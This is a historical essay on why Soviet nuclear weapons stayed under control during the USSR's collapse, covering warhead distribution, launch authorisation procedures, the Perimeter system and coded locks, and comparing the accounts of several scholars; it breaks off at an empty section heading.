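# Why no Soviet nuclear weapon was used when the Soviet Union collapsed

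## The Soviet arsenal and the fears of 1991

The Soviet Union, a federation of fifteen republics, dissolved in December 1991. It had about 27,000 nuclear warheads, more than any other country, and no state with nuclear weapons had broken up before. Between January 1990 and mid-1992 there was ethnic violence, an attempted coup, the dissolution itself, and then a dispute among the successor governments over the weapons. Nobody fired a nuclear weapon during this period, and there is no proof that any went missing. Writers on the subject usually credit some combination of four safeguards: a launch needed the agreement of several senior people, coded locks blocked the weapons, a separate corps of custodians kept many of the warheads, and the state chose the officers in charge carefully. Others give more weight to particular people who behaved well, to the absence of anyone who wanted to use a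 weapon, or to luck.

### The weapons and where they were

Strategic weapons are long-range weapons carried by intercontinental missiles, submarines and heavy bombers. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges, and the Soviet ones included artillery shells, torpedoes, air-defence warheads and bombs for smaller aircraft. Robert Norris's article *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, published in early 1992, gave one of the fullest public estimates of how many there were of each. Norris worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American group that kept count of the world's nuclear arsenals. His figures are for January 1992, when the withdrawal of tactical weapons to Russia was well under way. The tactical column below adds his separate figures for the ground forces, air defence, air force and navy.

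| Republic | Strategic | Tactical | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8,750 | 12,000 | 20,750 | 77% |
| Ukraine | 1,750 | 2,275 | 4,025 | 15% |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 | 5% |
| Belarus | 100 | 725 | 825 | 3% |
| All | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 | 100% |

The strategic figures are firmer, because the START arms treaty of July 1991 had obliged both superpowers to exchange data. All the missile submarines had their bases in Russia. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles and 33 heavy bombers, Kazakhstan had 104 of the very large SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, and Belarus had 72 single-warhead missiles on road-mobile launchers. De Andreis and Calogero (1995) pointed out in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* that Ukraine and Kazakhstan would each have had more nuclear warheads than Britain, France and China put together. The National Security Archive published a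 CIA listing of the strategic warheads in the three republics in *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Its total, 3,429, is close to Norris's 3,250.

No such exchange of data covered the tactical weapons, and Soviet officials would neither confirm nor deny where they were. Even the total depends on which warheads are counted. Norris thought it might exceed 30,000 if retired warheads awaiting dismantling were included, and Mark Kramer's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* (1991) gave 33,000.

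The main dates are these:

- January 1990: during violence in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, nationalists reportedly try to seize tactical weapons.
- 18 to 21 August 1991: a group of senior officials, the Emergency Committee, isolates President Mikhail Gorbachev and tries to take power. The attempt collapses.
- 27 September and 5 October 1991: President George Bush, and then Gorbachev, pledge to pull back most of their tactical weapons.
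- December 1991: Ukraine votes for independence on the 1st. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus proclaim a Commonwealth of Independent States on the 8th, eight more republics join by the 21st, and Gorbachev resigns on the 25th.
- May 1992: the last tactical weapons outside Russia leave Ukraine, ahead of a deadline of 1 July.
- 1996: the last strategic warheads outside Russia leave for Russian territory.

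Sources disagree on how many republics still had nuclear weapons at the time of the coup. De Andreis and Calogero believed that tactical weapons had once been in all fifteen. By their account, the army had cleared Armenia and Azerbaijan well before August 1991 and cleared the three Baltic states just after it, which left ten republics. Bruce Blair, an American former missile launch officer who had interviewed many veterans of the Soviet rocket forces, also wrote of about ten in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R*. The arms-control scholar Nikolai Sokov, in his chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), thinks that the scare in Baku set off a general withdrawal, and that by the spring of 1991 tactical weapons remained only in the four republics that also had strategic ones. But Norris quotes Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev as saying that tactical weapons were in "practically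 all Union republics" as late as December 1990. For both to be right, the army would have had to clear most of the country in a few months. Sokov concedes that the date is hard to establish, since the army moved the weapons in almost complete secrecy. The date matters because, if Sokov is right, the most scattered part of the arsenal was already confined to four republics when the coup began.

### Positive and negative control

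A nuclear command system must ensure that the forces will use their weapons when properly ordered to (positive control) and that nobody will use them without a proper order (negative control). Strengthening one makes the other harder to achieve.

De Andreis and Calogero give the example of a warhead that the army stores apart from its missile. A thief or a panicked crew must then get hold of two things instead of one, but so must a crew with a legitimate order, which may have only minutes to act. The same conflict affects the whole system. During the cold war each side feared that an enemy strike would destroy its weapons, or kill the people who could order a reply, before the reply had begun. The remedy was to scatter the weapons, keep them moving, and let lower commanders act if they lost touch with the capital. Security instead requires a few well-guarded sites, as little movement as possible,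 and codes that stay at the top until the last moment. Bruno Tertrais describes this dilemma in the introduction to the volume he edited with Sokolski. He borrows the political scientist Peter Feaver's shorthand that the weapons must "always" fire on a proper order and "never" without one. Tertrais thinks that in practice procedures have tended to favour "always".

The Soviet Union put more weight than the United States on preventing accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. De Andreis and Calogero found that almost every category of Soviet nuclear force stood at a lower level of alert than its American counterpart. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) found no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, a practice that caused several American accidents. But Soviet missiles in their silos carried live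 warheads, and the military kept thousands of tactical warheads in depots at or near the bases of the troops who would have fired them. By 1991 many of those depots were in republics that were becoming independent.

Negative control, which keeps weapons from being fired without a proper order, also depends on agreement about who may give that order. Planners had little reason to question that agreement in quieter times, but it failed for three days in August 1991. In December the Soviet Union, whose president had been entitled to give the order, ceased to exist.

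### Four dangers

People who worried about "loose nukes" in 1991, and many who have since written about the period, tended to treat several different dangers as one. Sokov sorts them into two groups. In the first, the state loses physical control of weapons because outsiders capture them or because the country breaks up and it becomes unclear who owns them. In the second, the state keeps its weapons but loses control over their use. Its leaders may be unable to get an order through, or the wrong people may gain the power to give it. Officers in charge of weapons may gain the ability to fire them, or an intruder may get into the command system. The dangers that could have led to a nuclear explosion or a new nuclear power can be reduced to four.

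In the most familiar form of unauthorised launch, a few angry, deranged or bribed officers at a launch post might fire their missiles without an order from those entitled to give it. The obstacle is technical, since the General Staff, the central military command in Moscow, holds the codes they need.

One fear was that an outside group, such as nationalists, criminals or mutinous soldiers, might seize a weapon. They would have to get past the guards, carry off a warhead and find a way to set it off, and the last step could take far longer than the others. Tactical weapons were the more likely target because they were smaller, more numerous and closer to the unrest.

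The locks are little help against a usurper who sends an order down the proper channels, because the people who hold the unlock codes are his subordinates or accomplices. A rule that several officials must act together can stop him, and so can someone in the chain of command who refuses the order.

Several states might inherit weapons without anyone breaking a rule. If each new government with missiles on its territory paid the troops who looked after them and asked those troops for an oath of loyalty, one nuclear power would become four. An immediate launch was less of a danger than a struggle over custody, or a launch years later by a state that did not exist when the missiles were installed.

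Sokov finds at least four of his types of loss of control across three crises between 1990 and 1992. In Baku there was an attempt to seize weapons, and the coup gave the wrong people the power to order a launch. The break-up raised the problem of inheritance and, if the categories are stretched somewhat, several of the other types at once. Because the dangers differed, a safeguard that worked in one crisis may have been irrelevant in another.

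### What Western observers feared

In the autumn of 1992, Blair described three fears that people had held a year earlier. The first was that the Soviet Union would break up into several nuclear states, whose dispute over custody of the weapons might turn violent. Ukraine worried him most because its leaders could see the weapons as a source of prestige, bargaining power and money, and as a counterweight to Russia.

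His second fear was a breakdown of operational control, which covered three of the four dangers. While the army was shipping thousands of warheads back to Russia, renegades might steal or buy some and sell them abroad. A second coup might draw the weapons into a struggle for power. Worst of all, low-ranking crews whose discipline had collapsed might launch strategic missiles.

The third fear was that detonators, fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) and unpaid scientists might end up in Iran, Iraq or Libya and help those countries build their own bombs.

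Officials in Washington said much the same in public. Kramer reports that William Webster, on leaving the CIA in May 1991, warned that the Soviet Union could dissolve into a group of nuclear powers. In December the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 weapons and kept hold of 99 per cent of them, as many as 250 could still escape control. Cheney was only working out what a one per cent failure would mean, and he gave no reason to think that one per cent was the right figure, though the National Security Archive calls his statement a prediction.

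The most carefully argued warning came from Kurt Campbell and colleagues at Harvard, in a November 1991 report that De Andreis and Calogero quote at length. They accepted that Soviet engineers had guarded against madness, terrorism and perhaps a minor mutiny. But they wrote that to suppose anyone had built in protection against revolution, the secession of republics and widespread civil chaos "stretches credulity to the breaking point". A description of how the system was supposed to work was therefore poor evidence of how it would work while the society around it was collapsing.

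Kramer, writing just after the coup, thought most of the fear misplaced. He put the chance that separatists would ever capture a nuclear weapon at "virtually zero", and the chance that they could use one at nothing for practical purposes. His reasons were specific. Nearly all the long-range missiles were in republics without violent unrest. The army stored tactical warheads apart from their launchers, and since the spring of 1990 it had been taking them out of the Baltic and Caucasian republics. The KGB, the state security service, had strengthened the guard on the rest. As for the coup, Kramer argued that confusion at the top made a launch harder, because a launch needed a precise series of actions by several people. He also noticed who profited from the alarm. Hardliners in Moscow used the prospect of "fifteen nuclear powers" against republics that wanted independence, and Gorbachev used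 the prospect of nuclear chaos when he asked the West for money. (Some Americans had a use for it too: Blair records that the fear of a stray missile raised support in Congress for missile defence.)

Kramer and the Harvard group disagree less than their tone suggests. Kramer's case that the weapons were safe is strongest on the threat of a raid by insurgents, and it assumes that the army and the KGB would go on obeying a government in Moscow. The Harvard group worried about what would happen if they stopped. Kramer was too confident about who would inherit the weapons. He believed Ukrainian officials who said they did not intend to claim them, but within months Ukraine was asserting rights over the weapons. The army did go on obeying Moscow, however, and most of the warheads outside Russia were returned there, much as he expected.

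Most informed observers stood somewhere between the two. CIA analysts judged in September 1991 that control was generally adequate unless there was a major crisis such as a nationwide civil war. Baker Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought that the arsenal had probably passed to the coup leaders for three days, but still called the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch slight. Ashton Carter, one of Campbell's co-authors, described the Soviet record of control as "impressive" in *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union*, while warning that the break-up posed a new form of nuclear danger. Blair thought Soviet safeguards stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. But he added that the organisation must have a breaking point, after which people with enough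 time could get round almost any lock.

### The evidence

Very few documents show what happened inside the Soviet system. Podvig, who has studied its nuclear accidents and false alarms closely, finds that documents on them are "virtually nonexistent" and that nearly everything known comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known but less sure about smaller ones, and says some mishaps during the large-scale movement of tactical weapons may have gone unreported. Carter wrote in an early assessment that the Soviet Union had controlled its weapons since 1949 without a single major incident, but Podvig has since counted three submarines that sank with 25 nuclear weapons aboard.

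An inventory would not settle the matter either. In December 1991 a general of the 12th Main Directorate, the Defence Ministry body that looked after the warheads, said that every warhead had a serial number that inspectors could use to track it from factory to dismantling. But Soviet and Russian officers told Sokov in the early 1990s that record-keeping was often substandard during the hurried withdrawals. Both accounts may be true, if the general was describing the rules and the officers were describing the practice. Reports of missing warheads have circulated for years, and Sokov found no evidence for any of them. That is reassuring, though a complete count would be stronger evidence.

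Witnesses also had reasons to shade their accounts. The leaders of the coup faced prosecution, the officers who opposed them had reputations to gain, and custodians of nuclear weapons are reluctant to admit that they nearly lost some. Henry Sokolski, in his preface to the volume he edited with Tertrais, warns that people in such crises may later find it in their interest "to embellish or lie". Even honest observers could judge the same uneventful result differently. In 1992, Blair called Russia's performance over the previous year flawless. Sokov, who could draw on interviews with people who had been there, concluded that control had hung "on a very thin thread". His fullest account of the fighting in Baku comes from one participant, who spoke anonymously in the summer of 1991, and a second source confirmed only the outline.

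## Who could order a launch

In the late 1980s, launching Soviet strategic weapons required several people to act in a set order, and the equipment could not carry a launch order to the missiles until the country's leaders had done their part. People who credit good design for the outcome of 1991 usually begin with this procedure, but they disagree about which officials had to act and what the generals could have done without them.

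Most published accounts of the procedure go back to three men, so agreement between two books is often not independent confirmation. Blair drew on his interviews with Soviet veterans for *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated the land-based long-range missiles, wrote *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003). Gennady Khromov, who had worked since the 1960s with the commission in charge of the Soviet arms industry, answered Podvig's questions in the years before his death in 2007.

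### Planning to retaliate

In the 1950s a launch needed little special equipment. Custodians kept the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft and would release them only on an order from the top. In the second half of the 1960s the military began to keep missiles in silos with the warheads already fitted, under the control of the crews who would fire them. The General Staff would have sent a launch order over ordinary military communications, with a code for the crew to check against one it already held. The crew needed the code to confirm that the order was genuine, but the weapons had no coded locks yet, so the missile would have worked without it.

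Podvig traces the later system to a dispute in the late 1960s over which missiles to build. Rival design bureaus promoted different missiles and different theories of how to use them, and insiders called the dispute the "small civil war". The commission that the government set up to settle it recommended that the country plan to absorb an American attack and then strike back with whatever survived, which specialists call retaliation after a ride-out.

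Soviet planners also considered launch on warning, firing as soon as satellites or radars report incoming missiles, and rejected it. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, and those on its own territory would detect the missiles too late for anyone to weigh a decision. The satellites that it began to develop in the early 1970s would not add much time. The planners also saw no need to hurry, because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumes that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

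Whether leaders planned to fire on warning or wait until they were hit affected who could order a launch. Leaders who mean to fire on warning must keep their missiles ready to launch within minutes and let someone give the order with little consultation. Leaders who mean to wait can keep the launch system disconnected until trouble starts and require several people to agree, because they can still retaliate after a delay. But they must make sure that an order still gets through after the first warheads have landed.

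In the early 1980s the planners went some way towards a faster launch. They hardened the missiles, silos and communications so that a missile could lift off while warheads were still striking the silos around it, a capability called launch from under attack. Khromov thought the programme, especially its electronics, had cost as much as building the hardened silos a decade earlier. Even then, he told Podvig, the order to launch could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

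The engineers who designed the command system in the 1970s studied questions such as how many people should take part in a decision. They also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision between the Earth and a large asteroid. Podvig heard this from Khromov in 2002 and gives no figure. The target is good evidence that the designers took negative control seriously, but not that they achieved it. The danger in August 1991 was a conspiracy among generals, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of that the way an engineer can estimate how often a circuit will fail.

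### From warning to launch order

If Soviet satellites and radars had reported missiles rising from the United States, the early-warning system would have classed the alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The alarm would have gone from the command post of the early-warning army to that of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the central command post of the General Staff. Officers at each post would have checked it against other information, including satellite pictures, although a large enough alarm may have gone up the line automatically. Krokus terminals would have shown senior commanders the size of the attack and the predicted area of impact.

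One officer could set off an attack warning by himself. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing his equipment to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated an attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated warheads were due to land, and nobody had started the launch procedure.

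If the officers at the General Staff had believed an alarm, the duty officer would have called the leaders together over Kavkaz, a secure network used only for this purpose. Kavkaz fed into Kazbek, the wider command system that linked the leaders, the General Staff and the strategic forces. Each leader would have taken part through a Cheget, the portable terminal that newspapers call the "nuclear briefcase". According to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), Kazbek became fully operational and the Chegets entered service in 1985. General secretaries before Gorbachev had therefore mostly managed without a Cheget.

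The Cheget, or "nuclear briefcase", could not fire missiles. It let its holder follow the alarm, talk to the other holders and send an authorisation. Lewis and Tertrais describe it as neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. It also depended on other people. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates testimony from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's terminal, which Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, the prosecutors who investigated the coup, had published. Nine General Staff officers went with Gorbachev on his holiday in August 1991 and worked in watches of three, two operators and a signals officer. They took orders only from the president, but their lines to Moscow belonged to the KGB, which could cut him off.

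#### The preliminary command

If the leaders on the call agreed that an attack might be under way, they would use their terminals to send the preliminary command. This command connected the links that would carry a launch order down to the missiles, but it did not itself order a launch. In peacetime those links were disconnected, and the combat systems were, as Podvig puts it, physically incapable of executing an order to launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the 2001 reference book on Russian nuclear forces that Podvig edited, adds that after the preliminary command the system could also transmit the codes that released the weapons.

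In peacetime, then, a launch crew that went mad could not launch its missiles by turning its keys, and a launch order sent on impulse by an officer in Moscow would have had no effect. In a crisis, the General Staff could raise the alert, man the reserve command posts and open extra channels on its own authority. On Podvig's account, it could not issue the preliminary command without the leaders. The leaders could issue that command on suspicion, since nothing irreversible followed. Podvig thinks this is why the most famous Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, was less dangerous than its reputation suggests. A new satellite system reported several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. If the General Staff had believed it, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited.

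Gennady Pavlov, who had spent thirty years with the Soviet missile command, described a different sequence to an American Senate subcommittee in September 1991. In his version, the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the strategic services formed the preliminary command themselves. It warned the troops and gave launch crews access to the equipment and secret documents they would need, though not the full right to use them. The political leaders then issued a "permission command", after which the military decided on a "direct command" to fire. Each step had a time limit, and if it ran out, the mechanism that blocked the missiles came back on.

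Part of this conflict is about words. Yarynich also reserved the name "preliminary command" for an order that raised the alert, and Podvig says that his preliminary command covers what Yarynich called the permission and direct commands. All three say the leaders had to consent before any launch. But terminology aside, if Pavlov was right, the generals could on their own bring the crews closer to readiness than Podvig's account allows.

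In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to raise the alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Yarynich wrote that a single division obeyed and that everyone else recognised the error. That response may be reassuring, but it may also mean that officers were used to treating orders from the system as probable faults. The order did not connect any part of the launch system, and the division that obeyed it was no closer to being able to fire.

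#### Confirming the attack

After the preliminary command, the General Staff would have waited for proof of an attack, which it expected from sensors that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders could still decide not to retaliate. Khromov believed they might have dismissed a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

Not everyone accepts that the Soviet Union would have waited for warheads to strike before launching. *Strategic Command and Control*, a late-1990s survey by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a system built on launch on warning, in which the military expected to have permission to fire within ten minutes. The 2001 chapter also treats launch on warning as one of the main options, with leaders able to order a launch once satellites had detected the missiles and radars had confirmed them. Khromov wrote corrections in the Russian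 edition of that book. He thought its terms were borrowed from American usage, and that the Russian phrase Western writers translate as "launch on warning" meant a launch after the first warheads had struck.

Podvig now agrees with Khromov, with a reservation. The leaders could technically have ordered a launch on the evidence of radars and satellites alone, but he thinks it would have been extremely risky and that they did not plan to do it. None of the known Soviet false alarms went as far as the launch procedure, which supports his view. The best-known counter-example came after the Soviet collapse, in January 1995, when Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket from Norway. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his Cheget. The FAS survey says that Yeltsin was perhaps two minutes short of a deadline for launching a response. Podvig reports that no disinterested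 source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that aides showed Yeltsin how his worked a day later.

The difference matters less for the events of 1991 than it might seem, because on either view somebody had to report an attack before the leaders could order a reply.

#### The launch order

Once satisfied, the supreme commander (the general secretary of the party, and from 1990 the president) would have told the General Staff to launch. The central command post would then have sent the launch order with a code to prove it was genuine, a code for the plan of attack, and the codes that unlocked the weapons. The order would have gone over the Signal network to the Strategic Rocket Forces and over the KSBU network to the navy and air force, with many reserve channels as backup. Lewis and Tertrais, citing Blair, say that until at least the early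 1990s the General Staff and the commander of each service had to send two different codes. In the launch post, two officers had to act at the same time.

The president could not complete this stage alone because he did not have the unlock codes. A service commander had only his own part of the codes, and a crew had none until the order arrived, so neither could complete it alone.

The General Staff could also bypass the crews by launching land-based missiles by remote control from command centres near Moscow and elsewhere. The FAS survey mentions this as a second method, alongside the American practice of sending codes to the officers at the missiles. Because remote launch did not need the crews, a rebellious crew could do less harm, but a crew that doubted an order would have had no chance to refuse it.

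### Why a first strike was harder

In addition to the preliminary command, a launch order required a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that the command system would not accept the supreme commander's order without this signal, and supposes that the system's designers wanted to rule out a strike by mistake.

If the Soviet Union had struck first, there would have been no enemy missiles to trigger the signal, so officers at the General Staff's central command post would have had to generate it by hand. They were to do so when the supreme commander and the defence minister both ordered it. A leader who had lost his temper or his reason therefore could not have started a nuclear war without the defence minister's agreement and the cooperation of those officers.

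The procedure suited a force that existed to retaliate. An outside attack would itself produce the signal, so the extra step would not delay retaliation, the case the planners cared about most. It would slow only a first strike, which they said they did not intend. Moscow had publicly renounced the first use of nuclear weapons in 1982, though many in the West doubted the pledge. The procedure would not have helped against two officials who agreed with each other, so it guarded against an unbalanced leader more than against a plot. The plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister.

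It is also unclear how much of this was enforced by hardware. The 2001 chapter describes who would give the order to create the signal, but does not mention a device that would have stopped the officers at the post from creating it without that order. According to the chapter, there was almost no public information on the command system, and its main source is a book that Blair published in 1995. Its account of the signal is plausible and detailed, but not well corroborated.

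### Perimeter

Soviet engineers built Perimeter so that an order to retaliate could still go out if the first explosions had killed everyone authorized to give it. It consisted of command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads, and the posts that controlled them. A rocket in flight would broadcast the launch order and the unlock codes over the missile fields for between 20 and 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch without action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the order too, directly or through relay stations.

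The Soviet military tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984, and American intelligence observed the test without understanding it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed the main points. The General Staff, in a mock war room in Leningrad, sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test range. The rocket flew within radio range of the SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One of the missiles launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to the target area in Kamchatka.

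Accounts of when Perimeter could be used differ in detail but share three main conditions. The supreme commander must have authorised it beforehand, most probably at the same time as the preliminary command, sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communications with the leadership must have failed. Podvig adds that the General Staff's central command post must also have gone silent. Only then could the officers at a reserve command post send the launch order themselves.

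Cutting a president's telephone lines in peacetime would have met at most one of the conditions for activating the backup system. There would have been no explosions and no authorisation, and the General Staff would still have been working in Moscow. The KGB could therefore isolate Gorbachev in August 1991 without any danger of setting off the backup system as if the United States had attacked.

The argument would be weaker if Perimeter had run by itself. According to the 2001 chapter, its designers rejected a plan for such a system. The supreme commander would have switched it on at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would have taken off unless someone sent a stop order within a certain time. The designers rejected the plan partly because the stop order might fail. In 1993 Blair had described Perimeter as a "doomsday machine" that was automatic apart from a small team with some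 mechanical duties, and David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) takes its title from the popular name for an automatic system of this kind.

Podvig found traces of the same idea in Soviet documents of the 1980s. One proposal was to turn on the automatic mode in a period of threat and tell the Americans, so that they would see no advantage in killing the Soviet leaders. The documents, which are stronger evidence here than interviews, show fairly clearly that the proposal lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated this way. Podvig does not claim to know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had, but he concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to judge the situation before a launch.

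Blair's version would not change the answer for 1991. In his account, the General Staff had to switch the system on by sending part of the unlock codes, and the system could form an order only after it detected nuclear explosions.

### Disputes over who held the power

The accounts disagree most about the three Chegets. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff unit responsible for the president's link to the nuclear forces, told prosecutors after the coup that the system assigned terminals to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Yarynich did not mention a terminal for the chief of the General Staff, and Lewis and Tertrais say only that the chief probably had one. *Global Risk*, a later FAS survey, still calls the purpose of the extra briefcases "a bit of a mystery".

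Blair believed that until 1991 the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had to authorise a launch together. In his account, the president and the defence minister each sent a separate code, and the chief of the General Staff combined the two and added his own. Yarynich also wrote that the three prepared the authorisation together. Lewis and Tertrais suggest from this that the defence minister confirmed the president's order on the political side and the chief of the General Staff confirmed it on the military side, and that a refusal by either would have prevented a launch. In the 2001 chapter, by contrast, only the supreme commander could issue the preliminary command, and the other two advised him. The FAS survey from the 1990s lists the three officials with an "or" between them, which suggests that any one of them could authorise a launch.

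Podvig says there is no reliable information about who had to be on the call, but he is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. The General Staff kept the unlock codes and would have had to send the order, so it matters less whether its chief had a formal veto.

The witnesses contradict one another about what could happen if the president was out of contact. Boldyrev testified that if the president's terminal lost its connection to the central command post, the whole system for commanding the strategic forces was disabled. Yuri Maslyukov, who had headed the commission that supervised the arms industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation. Tsypkin took both statements from the book by the two prosecutors.

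Stepankov, one of the two, sided with Maslyukov. In *Whose Nuclear Button?* (The Moscow Times, 1992), he concludes from his interviews with officers that supreme generals of the army and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces throughout the coup, and that this was "the true value of the 'briefcase'". His main evidence is Boldyrev's behaviour. Boldyrev learned after 5 p.m. on 18 August that the line to Gorbachev's terminal was down, asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. He would surely have stayed if he had believed that his country had just lost the power to retaliate. But his behaviour is weaker evidence than his testimony about the system's design, because he had heard only of a breakdown of unknown cause, which could have been an ordinary fault.

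The two statements may concern different situations. Boldyrev could have meant the ordinary procedure, in which the leaders would authorise a launch over Kazbek while they were alive and in touch. Maslyukov was speaking of retaliation, which planners had worked hard to make possible even if the president was dead. This does not fully resolve the conflict, because Perimeter needed the supreme commander's prior authorisation, and a president cut off by others in peacetime would not have given it. If Maslyukov was right even about that case, the General Staff had another way to launch without the president, which neither man described in his statement.

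A lawful successor to the president might also have been able to order a launch. Lewis and Tertrais, following Blair, say that in earlier years this right would have passed to a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In the last years of the Soviet Union it would have passed to the vice president and then to the chairman of the Supreme Soviet, the parliament. The vice president's claim rested on a reserve Cheget, which would have come into use if the president died or left office. Tsypkin points out that only the military could activate it. The rule of succession therefore left officers of the General Staff to recognise the new president, and it had not been written with a contested presidency in mind.

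Blair went furthest in arguing that the generals could launch without the politicians. He wrote in a 1993 article that, contrary to public belief, the Soviet and American militaries each held all the codes needed for an all-out attack. In a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, he argued that the General Staff could start a missile attack with or without political permission. Lewis and Tertrais quote him as saying that the president and the defence minister had "the right to use nuclear weapons", while the chief of the General Staff and the service commanders together had the ability. An unnamed Western analyst also told The Moscow Times that most of the systems could be physically enabled without authorisation.

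Podvig holds that the forces could not execute a launch order until the leaders had sent the preliminary command. This seems to contradict Blair, but Blair was writing mainly about who held the codes, and Podvig is writing about whether the links were connected. The officers who ran the equipment at both ends of those links also belonged to the General Staff. Enough of them, acting together and with time to work on the equipment, could probably have connected the system and created the missile-attack signal themselves. It is much less likely that one general could have done so, or that a group could have done it without many other officers noticing. Even in Blair's account, the commanders of the services would have had to go along. Blair told the Senate subcommittee at which Pavlov testified that no set of safeguards can reliably prevent misconduct at the very top of a government.

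The Deseret News reported that Pavlov saw almost no chance of an illicit launch of strategic weapons. He was worried about tactical weapons, because the units that operated them had more independence than the missile forces. The Los Angeles Times (1991) gave another reason for concern, that tactical weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks. The long procedure that began with a conference over Kavkaz applied to strategic weapons. Whether someone could use an artillery shell in a depot depended much more on the lock on the weapon and the people who held the key to the door.

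## The coded locks on missiles and warheads

A coded lock keeps a nuclear weapon or its launcher from working until someone enters the right code. Writers in English usually call the Soviet locks blocking devices and the American ones permissive action links, or PALs. A lock is a stronger safeguard than the earlier written codes, which only showed a crew that an order was genuine.

A lock's protection depends on where it is installed. Blair explains that in some weapons the lock is part of the warhead and goes wherever the warhead goes. In others it is on the aircraft or launcher, where it stops a bomb rack from releasing its bombs or a missile from beginning its final countdown. A lock on the launcher works well against a crew, who have a complete missile and lack only the code, but it is no use against thieves who take the warhead without the launcher.

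Some warheads also have sensors that prevent an explosion outside the weapon's normal use. A bomb may have to fall through the air before it can explode, and a ballistic missile's warhead is armed only after a sensor registers the acceleration of lift-off. De Andreis and Calogero cite Soviet spokesmen who claimed that at least some Soviet weapons had such sensors.

### From storage to locks

The earliest Soviet bombs hardly needed locks because the nuclear industry, which looked after them for the first decade, stored them as components that specialist crews had to assemble before anyone could use them. Military custodians took charge of the warheads in 1958 and also kept them in storage.

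Storage stopped being a safeguard once the armed forces wanted weapons ready to fire. Podvig describes how, from the late 1950s, the custodians handed nuclear torpedoes and early naval missiles over to a ship's crew when the ship took them aboard. The crews of the silo missiles of the later 1960s also had a complete weapon and little besides discipline to prevent a launch. Podvig writes that blocking devices came "much later" than the first weapons, and gives no date. Blair treats these electronic locks, on strategic weapons that stood on alert, as a substitute for the separate corps that guarded warheads in storage.

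The American lock grew out of a worry that allies could use American nuclear weapons without permission. In 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea of a lock. Late that year some of the committee's members inspected NATO bases in Europe. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, they saw aircraft in Germany and Turkey loaded with working nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot.

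The committee recommended electronic locks to President John F. Kennedy, who agreed. In *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), a White House memorandum, he committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those that American forces would fire. The planners worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents quoted by the National Security Archive. The government was in less of a hurry to lock the long-range missiles at home. The committee was uneasy about fitting locks to every weapon before anyone had experience using them, and in August 1963 a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), put off the decision on the main American land-based missile until a feasibility study was ready.

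The United States therefore locked its tactical weapons in Europe first. The Soviet Union ended up with nearly the reverse, with its best locks on long-range missiles and its worst on old tactical warheads. Soviet bombers, unlike the aircraft on the German runway, did not stand on alert with nuclear weapons aboard, and tactical warheads stayed in depots under their own guards. Armed missiles in silos therefore needed locks most, which is probably why they got the best ones.

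### What Pavlov and Blair told the Senate

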